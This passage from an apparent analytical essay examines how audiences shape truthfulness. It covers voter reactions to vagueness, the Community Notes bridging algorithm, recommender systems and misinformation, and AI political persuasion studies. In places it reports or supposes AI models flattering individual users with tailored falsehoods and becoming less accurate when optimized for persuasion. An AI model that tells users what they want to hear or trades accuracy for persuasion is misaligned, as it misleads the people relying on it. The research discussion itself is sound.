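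Voters don't accept every kind of vagueness, though. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, ran similar experiments with 1,593 German voters. A party whose position was a three-point range on a left–right scale won 49.5% of choices against a party with an exact position, so the range barely reduced its support. When Tiemann described the parties in words, about 40% of participants chose a party whose position was somewhere within a stated range, but only 25% chose one whose leaders had avoided taking positions during the campaign. These voters may have disliked the evasion more than the uncertainty, but Tiemann's design can't separate the two.

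Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None* also tested vagueness with a real candidate, Kamala Harris, whose position on health care was unclear before the 2020 election. Her vagueness gave her little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some participants. In real campaigns, opponents and journalists point out evasions, whereas participants in the survey experiments mostly saw a neutral description.

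All these studies concern what politicians intend to do, which voters can't look up. A vague answer to a factual question might fare worse, because some of the audience will know that a better one exists. Still, the German results suggest that voters penalize open refusal but may not penalize a broad statement that sounds like an answer. Requiring approval from both sides doesn't solve this problem by itself, since a true statement that one side dislikes may then never appear.

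### One newspaper per reader

A mixed audience penalizes a partisan falsehood as long as both sides hear it and one side objects. It rewards the truth much less reliably, because people may prefer a vague remark or a claim that fits a prejudice both sides share. Private messages remove the penalty but leave the shared prejudice in place.

An assistant that answers each user privately resembles a market with one newspaper per reader. Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula for the ideal slant can be applied to each reader separately, though they don't analyze such a market. If the data are 0.4 and readers' beliefs range from −1 to 1, the gloomiest reader gets a report of −0.3 and the most cheerful gets 0.7. The average error is 0.29, compared with 0.2 for a single common paper and 0.75 for two competing ones. In this example, tailoring is less accurate than a common message but much more accurate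 than two partisan papers, because nobody receives a more extreme report than they wanted.

A single paper for all readers loses its accuracy advantage when the truth surprises everyone in the same direction. If the data were 2, which is better than any reader expected, the average error would be 1 whether readers shared one paper or each had their own. All of them would like the news to be less good than it is, so putting them in the same audience wouldn't reduce the error.

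Competition between assistants would not necessarily help either. A single user whose views are known is a uniform audience, so the model implies that two assistants that both have information about those views would give the user the same slanted answer and compete on price. Comparing the two answers would not reveal the facts that both leave out. Other users might be getting answers with the opposite slant, but those answers are private, so a conscientious reader could not use them as a check.

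## Requiring approval from people who usually disagree

A mixed audience penalizes a partisan falsehood only if the people who object to it have a say. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), is designed to ensure that they do. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it gets diverse approval, meaning approval from people who usually disagree with each other. The system began in 2021 as Birdwatch. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook, Instagram, Threads and TikTok have since adopted versions of it.

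Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, explain why this rule might select accurate notes. Suppose one group tends to believe a false post and another doubts it. A note that only the believers like probably repeats the false claim. A note that only the doubters like probably corrects the claim, but won't persuade the people who need correcting. A note that both groups like probably corrects the claim in a way believers can accept.

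The argument fails if both groups share a mistaken belief, as a newspaper's readers may, or if the believers reject every accurate note.

### Three ways to count approval

Suppose someone posts the false claim from the cycle lane example, that the lane has ruined local shops. Three notes respond to it, and the same 80 cyclists and 20 shopkeepers rate each one. The table shows how many raters found each note helpful and how the notes score on three measures.

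| Note | Cyclists | Shopkeepers | Average approval | Lowest approval in any group | Approval after accounting for viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trade has gone up" (false) | 95% | 5% | 77% | 5% | 0.30 |
| "Trade has hardly changed" (true) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 |
| "The photo shows a different town" (true) | 100% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.55 |

The false note gets higher average approval than "Trade has hardly changed" because cyclists outnumber shopkeepers. The other two measures reverse that ranking, but they give different results for the note on the photo, which one group loves and the other is split over.

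Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used both of these measures to look for statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could support together (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025). The lowest approval in any group is easy to understand, but somebody has to define the groups first. With many groups, a statement can fail because one small group disapproves, or because that group's approval was estimated wrongly. The third measure, which Community Notes uses, identifies the opposing sides from the ratings.

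### How the algorithm works

Twitter's researchers set out the original method in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The model predicts the rating that rater u will give to note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is an overall constant, which reflects how often raters in general find notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater term, which is higher for generous raters.
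- i_n is the note term, which is higher for notes that people like whatever their viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint scores of the rater and the note. If both are positive or both are negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, it lowers the rating.

The system adjusts all the numbers together until its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible. People who rate notes alike end up with similar viewpoint scores, even though nobody labels them as being on the left or the right.

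In the cycle lane example, let μ be 0.2 and every rater term 0, and give cyclists a viewpoint score of 1 and shopkeepers a score of −1. For the false note, the model has to match an average rating of 0.95 among cyclists and 0.05 among shopkeepers. After subtracting the constant, that gives

i_n + f_n = 0.75 and i_n − f_n = −0.15

so the note term is 0.30 and the note's viewpoint score is 0.45. The model attributes more than half of the cyclists' enthusiasm to their viewpoint. "Trade has hardly changed" needs 0.50 from both groups, so its note term is 0.50 and its viewpoint score is 0.

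Under the original rule, X publishes a note if its note term is at least 0.40 and marks it as not helpful if the term is −0.08 or lower. Anything in between "needs more ratings" and stays hidden from the public. The public therefore sees the two true notes but not the false one.

The fitting process also penalizes large numbers, and it penalizes a large note term five times as heavily as a large viewpoint score. This matters most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose 40 cyclists all find a note helpful and no shopkeeper has rated it. The cyclists' ratings are 0.8 above the constant, but they don't show whether the note is good or merely suits cyclists. The penalty is smallest when the model attributes five sixths of the 0.8 to viewpoint, which leaves a note term of about 0.13. The note will stay hidden until some shopkeepers approve too, however many more cyclists do.

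After fitting the model once, the system drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, along with people who have written too many unpopular notes. It then refits the model. These filters removed about half the raters in the original data. X has since added separate models for some regions, languages and topics.

Recommender systems, which choose films or posts for each user, often use the same kind of formula to find items whose viewpoint score matches the user's. Community Notes instead estimates that match so that it can exclude its effect from a note's score.

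### Accuracy, belief and sharing

In the best-known study of Community Notes' accuracy, researchers at the University of California San Diego randomly sampled 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the first year after the tool's launch in December 2022. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, as CIDRAP reported in *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). About 49% of the notes cited highly credible sources, and 7% cited sources of low credibility.

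This is a high rate for volunteers writing about a divisive medical subject. But we can't tell from it how accurate the notes would have been under a simpler rule, because that would require a comparison with the notes that rule would have chosen.

Wojcik and colleagues compared two rules for selecting notes, though they measured the notes' effect on belief rather than their accuracy. During the pilot, Birdwatch had recommended notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, whoever those raters were. The new algorithm looked for approval from raters who usually disagreed. In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, some of whom saw misleading tweets alone and some of whom saw them with notes. Notes that passed the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, while notes that the new algorithm selected made them 41% less likely. Republicans were about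 10 percentage points more likely to find the new algorithm's notes helpful than the old rule's, and Democrats were about 3 points more likely.

The advantage may be smaller than it looks. Twitter used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and the top result in such a comparison is often partly due to luck. In a second survey in April 2022, notes reduced agreement by about 26%, but that survey covered a different set of notes and had no vote count for comparison. Belief is also an imperfect test, since a persuasive false note could change people's minds too.

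Readers may trust notes for reasons unrelated to how X selects them. Research reviewed in *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that people trust notes more than bare warning labels mainly because notes explain what is wrong with the post.

The evidence on whether Community Notes reduce sharing is mixed. In a randomized test by Twitter, users who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it than users who didn't. But notes can't affect people who saw the post before the note appeared. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

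Delay may explain part of the conflict. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, calculated that notes take an average of 26 hours to appear. They also review a study that put the delay at 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. That study found that reposts fell by nearly half once a note was attached. Halving the spread that remains at that point reduces the total by only about 10%, so a note can have a large effect on the people who see it but little effect on the post's total spread.

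### True notes that stay hidden

Mohammadi and colleagues found that X published only 8.3% of all notes over the first four years, and that 87.7% never got beyond "needs more ratings". Many notes are poor, and some merely argue that a post needs no note, so a low rate isn't necessarily a fault. Finding out whether the rule withholds good notes requires checking the unpublished ones.

For *How X's Community Notes System Falls Short on Misleading Election Claims* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has strongly criticized X, identified 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election whose notes had received at least 150 ratings. It counted a note as accurate if the note explained why the post was misleading, cited a reputable source and agreed with an independent fact-check. It found that 209 of the posts, or 74%, had an accurate note that X never showed to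 the public.

The 74% is a share of posts, some of which had no accurate note, though news reports often describe it as a share of accurate notes. Of the 283 posts, 20 displayed a note. If those 20 notes were all accurate, 229 posts had an accurate note available, and X did not display it on 91% of them. The sample can't represent all of Community Notes because it covers one contentious subject and includes only posts whose notes attracted many ratings. According to Silicon UK's *X's Community Notes Fails To Stem US Election Misinformation*, X replied that hundreds of such notes had appeared on thousands of posts in the previous month, and that notes are effective because of their quality.

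The report also shows how delay can limit a note's reach. One post claimed that Joe Biden was having a medical emergency on Air Force One. A note appeared nearly 16 hours later and received 661,100 views, while the post received 23.3 million.

In June 2026, the rule failed on an easily checked fact. During the count in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, an automated news feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, then added the votes for another group a minute later. A screenshot taken between the two updates seemed to show that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000. He actually gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. County records contradicted the rumor, and a federal prosecutor from the Trump administration called it false.

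DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that spread a rumor about the election. X published none of the 51 notes that correctly debunked it. Most of them had plenty of ratings, but the raters were deadlocked. In effect, people who wanted to believe the rumor could block the correction. Requiring approval from people who usually disagree also kept eight notes that defended the rumor from appearing.

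More notes would not have solved this problem. Since February 2026, X's AI model Grok has drafted notes and revised them in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes and found that human feedback made them more helpful on average. X still published them less often than notes by humans or AI systems working alone, largely because too few people rated them. In the Los Angeles case, an early AI draft confirmed that the screenshot was real but left out that the claim about it was false. The tool later corrected the note, but that note didn't win approval from both sides either.

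### A second line of disagreement

The algorithm places every rater on a single line that mostly corresponds to left and right, but people can disagree in other ways. For example, if two conservatives who differ about whether to trust public health agencies both find a note helpful, the note has bridged a real disagreement that the algorithm may not detect.

In *Two Fault Lines* (2026), Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one viewpoint score for each rater and each note is enough. They rebuilt the basic model from 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes, then added a second score. More scores always help a model fit the data it was built from, so the researchers tested it on ratings they had held back. On a slightly later and smaller release of the data, the typical prediction error was 0.377 with no viewpoint scores, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third score reduced it only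 to 0.289.

The second score might reflect the subject of a note. To check, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' scores without notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine, then used those scores to predict ratings of notes on both subjects. The second score improved these predictions more than the first did. This is strong evidence that raters differ in some consistent way that a single score doesn't capture.

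It is less clear what the difference is. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as a difference in trust in institutions, because notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on the second line. But they did not measure trust directly, and part of the difference may be regional or linguistic. Borenstein and colleagues found a pattern that fits this interpretation. When notes linked to professional fact-checkers, raters were more likely to praise the sources, but also more likely to call them missing or unreliable.

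The second line matters for which notes appear. Among notes that hardly divided raters politically and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. The current rule would still reject many of the notes in this last group under a model with two lines, because their note terms were low in both versions of the model. Some may be less helpful. X would have to decide whether to require agreement on both lines, which would hide more notes than the present rule, or on either line, which would publish more.

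### Why are the published notes accurate?

The voting rule may partly explain the accuracy of the vaccine notes. It makes it hard for one side to publish a note just by outnumbering the other, and in the Los Angeles case it blocked every note that defended the rumor. But there are at least two other explanations.

One is that contributors mostly write accurate notes in the first place. In Los Angeles, 51 of the 60 notes were correct, so X would have had an 85% chance of publishing a correct note by picking one at random. This shows that a pool of notes can be fairly accurate before anyone applies the rule, though we can't judge from one easily disproved rumor how accurate notes are in general.

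The other is the demand for sources. X tells contributors to link to evidence, and Mohammadi and colleagues found a link in 79.6% of English-language notes. They also cite research in which notes with a source were much more likely to count as helpful, so some of the checking may have happened elsewhere. Borenstein and colleagues found links to professional fact-checkers in at least 5% of English notes, with 7% for notes rated helpful and 1% for those rated not helpful. They conclude that successful notes rely heavily on fact-checkers. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, agree that raters prefer notes with such links, but call the overall reliance minimal.

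The link counts support the more modest conclusion, but they may understate how much notes depend on fact-checks, because a contributor can learn from a fact-check which government table settles a question and then cite only the table. Many fact-checking organizations expect to lose funding after Meta decided to end its partnerships with them in the United States. If they do, the effect on notes could be larger than the 5% figure suggests.

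Researchers could separate these explanations by taking one pool of notes, selecting some by simple vote and others by diverse approval, and asking experts to check both sets without knowing which was which. Until someone does this, the vaccine study supports only the claim that a system with willing contributors, a demand for sources and a requirement for diverse approval can publish accurate notes on a divisive subject. It doesn't show that diverse approval would make statements accurate without the other two.

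Researchers have more direct evidence that the rule withholds true notes, because they have read and checked the withheld notes. The losses are probably greatest where people disagree most. Andreou and Sirivianos found that, among notes with at least five ratings, X published 27.2% of those about scams but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Differences in quality may explain some of this gap, but the Los Angeles notes show that disagreement among raters can also keep a plain fact from being published. A platform can accept such losses more easily than an assistant can, because it can leave a post without a note, while an assistant usually has to give its user an answer.

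Community Notes works because people on both sides rate the same text, but an assistant's private answer normally has one reader. To apply the rule to an assistant, a company would have to show the answer, or one like it, to people who disagree with that reader. Their ratings could penalize flattery that the reader enjoyed, but only if the company weighed them against the reader's approval.

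## Feeds that learn from each person and feeds that follow the crowd

A feed on Facebook, X or YouTube falls between a newspaper and an assistant. Each user gets a private selection, but the posts are public, so other people can read and answer them. A platform can rank the same posts by what the crowd liked or by what each user will probably like. This allows a fairly direct comparison of aggregate and individual approval.

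A popularity ranking counts the clicks, likes or shares each post has received and shows everyone the posts with the most. A personalized ranking predicts each user's reaction. Content-based methods do this by looking for posts on topics the user has liked before. Collaborative filtering uses patterns in behavior rather than topics. The user-based version finds people who shared the same posts as the user and recommends what else they shared. The item-based version finds posts that tend to appeal to the same people as the user's earlier choices. Matrix factorization predicts each user's reaction with the same kind of formula as Community Notes.

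Suppose 60 cyclists and 40 shopkeepers see four posts about the cycle lane.

| Post | Cyclists who click | Shopkeepers who click | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lane raised trade" (false) | 50% | 10% | 34 |
| "The lane ruined trade" (false) | 5% | 60% | 27 |
| "Trade hardly changed" (true) | 40% | 40% | 40 |
| "The mayor's brother built the lane" (false) | 45% | 50% | 47 |

A popularity ranking shows everyone the rumor about the mayor first and the true post second. A personalized ranking shows cyclists a post claiming that the lane raised trade and shopkeepers a post claiming that it ruined trade, and both groups see the true post third. Without the rumor, the popularity ranking would have put the true post first. Ranking by popularity demotes falsehoods that divide the crowd, but it promotes the ones that most people enjoy.

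### Comparing the rankings on real and simulated data

Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador (2021), in *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation*, collected the histories of 2,921 Twitter users who had posted or shared false claims about COVID-19. In one test, they trimmed each history until false claims made up a fifth of it. The popularity ranking then recommended only false claims. False claims made up 12–14% of each user's top ten recommendations with item-based filtering and 5–24% with user-based filtering, depending on the settings. Matrix factorization is also personalized, but at least 91% of its recommendations were false claims, because in these data it mostly recommended whatever was popular.

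The trimming had a large effect on this result. When the researchers left the histories untrimmed, the popularity ranking's top ten contained almost no false claims, and user-based filtering did worse than the popularity ranking, at 4–6%. Trimming had removed most of each person's ordinary posts, which probably left few that more than one person had shared, so the most popular posts in the trimmed data were very likely to be false.

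In *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*, Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023) kept the original mix of true and fake news and also simulated how stories spread after being recommended. Collaborative filtering put more fake news in people's top ten than the popularity ranking did, but fake stories spread further from the popularity ranking. In one simulation, people passed on a political story once enough of the accounts they followed had done so. The average fake story then reached 52% of the network from a popularity ranking, 12–15% from collaborative filtering and 7% from a content-based method. When a single contact could be enough, the gap was smaller, with fake stories reaching 73% from the popularity ranking and 52–56% from collaborative filtering.

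These findings are compatible because a popularity ranking shows everyone the same few stories, so a fake one among them starts with a very large audience. Collaborative filtering may recommend more fake stories in total, but each starts with fewer readers. A personalized algorithm can also behave like a popularity ranking. In Pathak and colleagues' data on health news, a method that used people's social ties recommended the most popular articles to nearly everyone, and the average fake story reached 99% of the network.

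A more recent simulation by Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*, also found that ranking by popularity did worst. It modelled 200 accounts and counted how many had engaged with fake content. On average, 48% did under a popularity ranking, 41% under random recommendations, 40% under user-based filtering, 27% under item-based filtering and 26% under a content-based method. User-based filtering barely improved on random recommendations, possibly because it grouped naive users together and recommended the same fakes to all of them. But the researchers gave each fake item 1.5 times the initial engagement of a real one, which biased the popularity ranking towards fakes from the start, so the simulation can't show whether popular posts really are less accurate.

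Personalized methods also differ a good deal from one another. In *The Role of Recommendation Algorithms in the Formation of Disinformation Networks*, Muñoz, Barba-Rojas and colleagues simulated 12 algorithms on tweets from 275 disinformation accounts and 275 journalists. A deep-learning method called DeepRank linked the disinformation accounts to each other most densely, while ConsisRec produced the most varied connections. So whether a feed is personalized is a poor guide to how much misinformation it will spread.

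### Does the feed choose, or does the user?

Simulations leave out much of what real users do, such as searching for videos, subscribing to channels and following links from other websites. Someone whose feed is full of conspiracy theories may have looked for them.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence that users' own demand matters more than YouTube's recommendations. The researchers used the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of whom had news diets dominated by far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three watched videos that YouTube recommended. On average, the recommended videos were less partisan than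 the person's own choices, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news. When accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few stayed on the homepage for longer.

This design separates the effect of recommendations from the effect of people's own choices much better than earlier audits did, but not completely, because YouTube had probably recommended some of the videos in a person's history. The study also measured the partisanship of channels, not the accuracy of videos, and it took place after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. YouTube said those changes had reduced the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%.

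An experiment during the 2020 US election came closer to measuring accuracy. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but they saw more untrustworthy content on both. So the accounts and pages people had chosen to follow supplied plenty of unreliable material even without the usual algorithm. In a related experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds reduced the amount of news people saw from untrustworthy sources. Resharing is a form of popularity, so this result supports the simulations in which popularity helped falsehoods spread.

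Facebook's algorithm predicts each user's reactions and can also demote sources that the company considers untrustworthy. Switching to a chronological feed removes both, so comparing the two feeds does not establish that predicting reactions makes a feed more reliable.

The evidence from Twitter, now X, gives the algorithm a larger role. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users' choices of whom to follow can't fully explain the difference, because the chronological feed already reflected those choices.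 Users also said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations.

The algorithm can also change whom people follow. In an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), X's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. Users who saw its selections began following conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. The experiment involved nearly 5,000 Americans for seven weeks in 2023, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions to the right, but switching it off for existing users had no comparable effect. The shifts were small, at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, a co-author told PsyPost (*X's feed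 algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*). Even so, a chronological feed is not a neutral record of what users want if an algorithm has already influenced whom they follow.

Neither of these experiments on X measured whether posts were true. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations* (2026) reports preliminary results from comparing YouTube's recommendations with claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated false. In this audit, 100 automated accounts visited news articles on other websites. When the browser allowed tracking, YouTube's recommendations afterwards became slightly more similar to the false claims. The increase was 0.0134 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and there was no such increase in private browsing. A video that debunks a claim may also closely resemble it, so this is weak evidence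 that tracking leads people to misinformation.

The Facebook and Instagram experiment is the most informative of these studies on accuracy, and it suggests that much of the misinformation in users' feeds comes from their own choices. The experiments on X show that an algorithm can still make a feed angrier and more partisan than those choices would. But none of these field studies compared a personalized ranking with a popularity ranking. A chronological feed can't substitute for a popularity ranking because it doesn't rank posts by anyone's approval.

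### Clicks, replies and considered opinions

A platform that ranks by individual approval still has to decide which reactions count. The algorithm that X published in 2023 predicted how likely each user was to reply to, retweet or like a post, among other reactions, and added up the weighted predictions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like.

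Suppose a user has a 2% chance of replying to a careful post, a 2% chance of retweeting it and a 6% chance of liking it. For a catchier post, the chances are 0.5%, 15% and 30%. Counting only these three reactions, the scores are

- careful post: 13.5 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.32
- catchy post: 13.5 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 ≈ 0.37

The catchy post ranks higher even though the user is only a quarter as likely to reply to it. Li and Gao argue that this ranking helps misinformation because people like and retweet quickly but have to think before they reply. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement for those that linked to low-credibility sources and 46% for those that linked to high-credibility sources.

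They then rebuilt the algorithm and simulated several alternatives using tweets about the 2024 election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility sources and sometimes increased it. Lowering a post's score when the algorithm predicted too few replies or quotations worked better, and it did not reduce engagement in the simulation. X instead cut the weight of replies to 5 in the version it published in August 2026. I would be cautious about treating replies as a sign of careful thought, though, because people also reply when they are angry.

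Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each of the roughly 20 they had read, then built each person a new feed from the ten tweets that person valued most. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own selection, but mostly because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people may therefore reveal what they want better than their clicks do, but it doesn't make them more willing to hear from opponents.

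### Comments and approval from both sides

Readers often learn that a post is false from the comments below it, but those can be personalized too. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 22 automated accounts to watch videos about the 2024 US election. TikTok ranked the comments on the same video differently for different accounts, especially near the top. The rankings differed most on videos with many comments and a strong partisan imbalance. Two people watching the same video may therefore not see the same objections to it.

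Ranking comments by total engagement gives the most active users the most influence. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, warn that small groups of extreme users can crowd out the moderate majority. They discuss "bridging systems", which instead reward ideas that bring people together. Meta has experimented with ranking comments this way, favoring those that get positive reactions from a diverse range of users. Such a ranking could promote a correction that both sides accept, but it could also bury one that one side dislikes, as Community Notes sometimes does. Judging its effect on truthfulness would therefore require checking the comments for accuracy.

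### What feeds can tell us about assistants

A feed can only select from what people have already posted. Before it can show Ana a claim that the cycle lane raised trade, somebody has to post that claim in public, where Ben can dispute it and a fact-checker can find it. An assistant can write a new falsehood just for her, such as that the lane will bring plenty of customers to the bicycle shop she hopes to open, and perhaps nobody else will ever see it. In this respect, studies of feeds probably understate how far an assistant could go in pleasing one person.

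In other respects, they may overstate the danger. Some people who post on social media want to deceive others, and a ranking algorithm that predicts only clicks will promote their posts if users click on them. An assistant's developer controls how its answers are written and can reward accuracy as well as approval.

The poor record of popularity rankings is also hard to apply to assistants. A popularity ranking can show the same false post to millions of people, whereas even an assistant trained on average ratings answers each user separately.

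## Political messages tailored to voters

Unlike a feed, a political campaign can write a different message for each group of voters and pay to show it only to that group. People who debate this practice often merge three questions: whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive, whether it makes them less truthful, and whether campaigns tell different voters incompatible things.

Suppose a candidate for mayor writes to cyclists promising a new cycle lane and to shopkeepers promising new parking spaces. If the street has room for both, she has tailored her messages without misleading anyone. If it has room for only one, she can't keep both promises, although each sounds reasonable alone. If she also tells the shopkeepers that an earlier lane ruined trade when it didn't, that claim is false whatever she tells the cyclists. Her letters may or may not win votes in any of these cases.

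### Does tailoring make messages more persuasive?

One way to tailor messages is to pick the existing message likely to work best on each type of voter. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), using machine learning to match messages to people. When all the messages concerned the same policy, matching them to people's party affiliation increased persuasion by about 70%. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment. Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that using more details about each person didn't help. Party affiliation sorts voters into only a few large groups, so these results give campaigns little reason to write a separate message for each individual.

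Language models have made it cheap to tailor political messages to individual voters. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts reported an experiment with 8,587 participants. They gave GPT-4 information that participants had provided about their backgrounds and politics, and the model wrote each person a message on one of four political issues. GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but the personal information gave them no clear advantage. According to the University of Oxford (2024), Margetts said the research challenged tech leaders' grand claims about microtargeting and showed how persuasive the model's best untargeted message was.

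Untargeted messages are hard to beat partly because campaigns can test them on large numbers of people. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments in which 51 US campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. A campaign that has found an advert most people respond to may gain little by writing a different one for each voter.

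In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

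The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the conversations. They gave some models the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labeled with details such as age, gender and party. They also used this information to help choose the most persuasive of several replies. On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the 9.4 points that the average conversation moved them. No method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive.

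Tailoring probably contributes more than these numbers show, because a model without a profile of the person can still respond to what they say. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from answering each person's objections, and some from making more arguments.

The results are also a poor guide to flattery. A persuader has a fixed conclusion and can use information about the listener only to choose arguments, while a speaker who wants approval can also change the conclusion. If Ana believes that the cycle lane raised trade, her profile may not help someone much in changing her mind, but a flatterer can use it to tell her what she wants to hear.

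AI can be very persuasive in any case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared it with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people may not choose to have long political conversations with AI outside a paid study. But language models are increasingly part of search engines, operating systems and other apps, as *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* points out, so people may meet political arguments without looking for them.

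### What persuasion does to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used another language model to check 466,769 claims that the models made. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The table shows the effects of four changes, in percentage points.

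| Change | Shift in opinion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model for persuasion | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Telling a model to make up facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The reward model in the second row predicted changes in opinion rather than which answer people would prefer. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations, then used it at each turn to choose the reply with the largest predicted change from at least 12 candidates. The figures in that row and the next are for openly available models, which they could train themselves.

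The last row suggests that the false claims were not what made the models persuasive. A model told to invent facts made more false claims but changed no more minds. Persuasion seems to depend on the number of claims a model makes, since each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. When GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

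None of the changes in the table requires a profile of the listener. A company could therefore reduce accuracy by optimizing for persuasion across all users, without tailoring messages to individuals. This doesn't contradict the theory that a mixed audience keeps speakers honest, because these conversations were private.

### Do campaigns tell voters incompatible things?

Evidence on this question is limited, partly because campaigns don't usually publish the messages they send privately. Hersh and Schaffner (2011) note in *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* that even researchers who obtain campaign letters usually can't find out who received them.

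They summarize two earlier studies that did obtain such letters. In the first, a random sample of Americans recorded the political mail they received. Candidates were more likely to discuss divisive social issues in the mail than in television adverts. In the second, mail for Hispanic voters was more likely to discuss social welfare and much more likely to include a picture of Latinos. These differences are in emphasis, like those between the mayoral candidate's letters about cycling and parking. A voter who saw all the letters would learn more about the candidate but might not find a contradiction.

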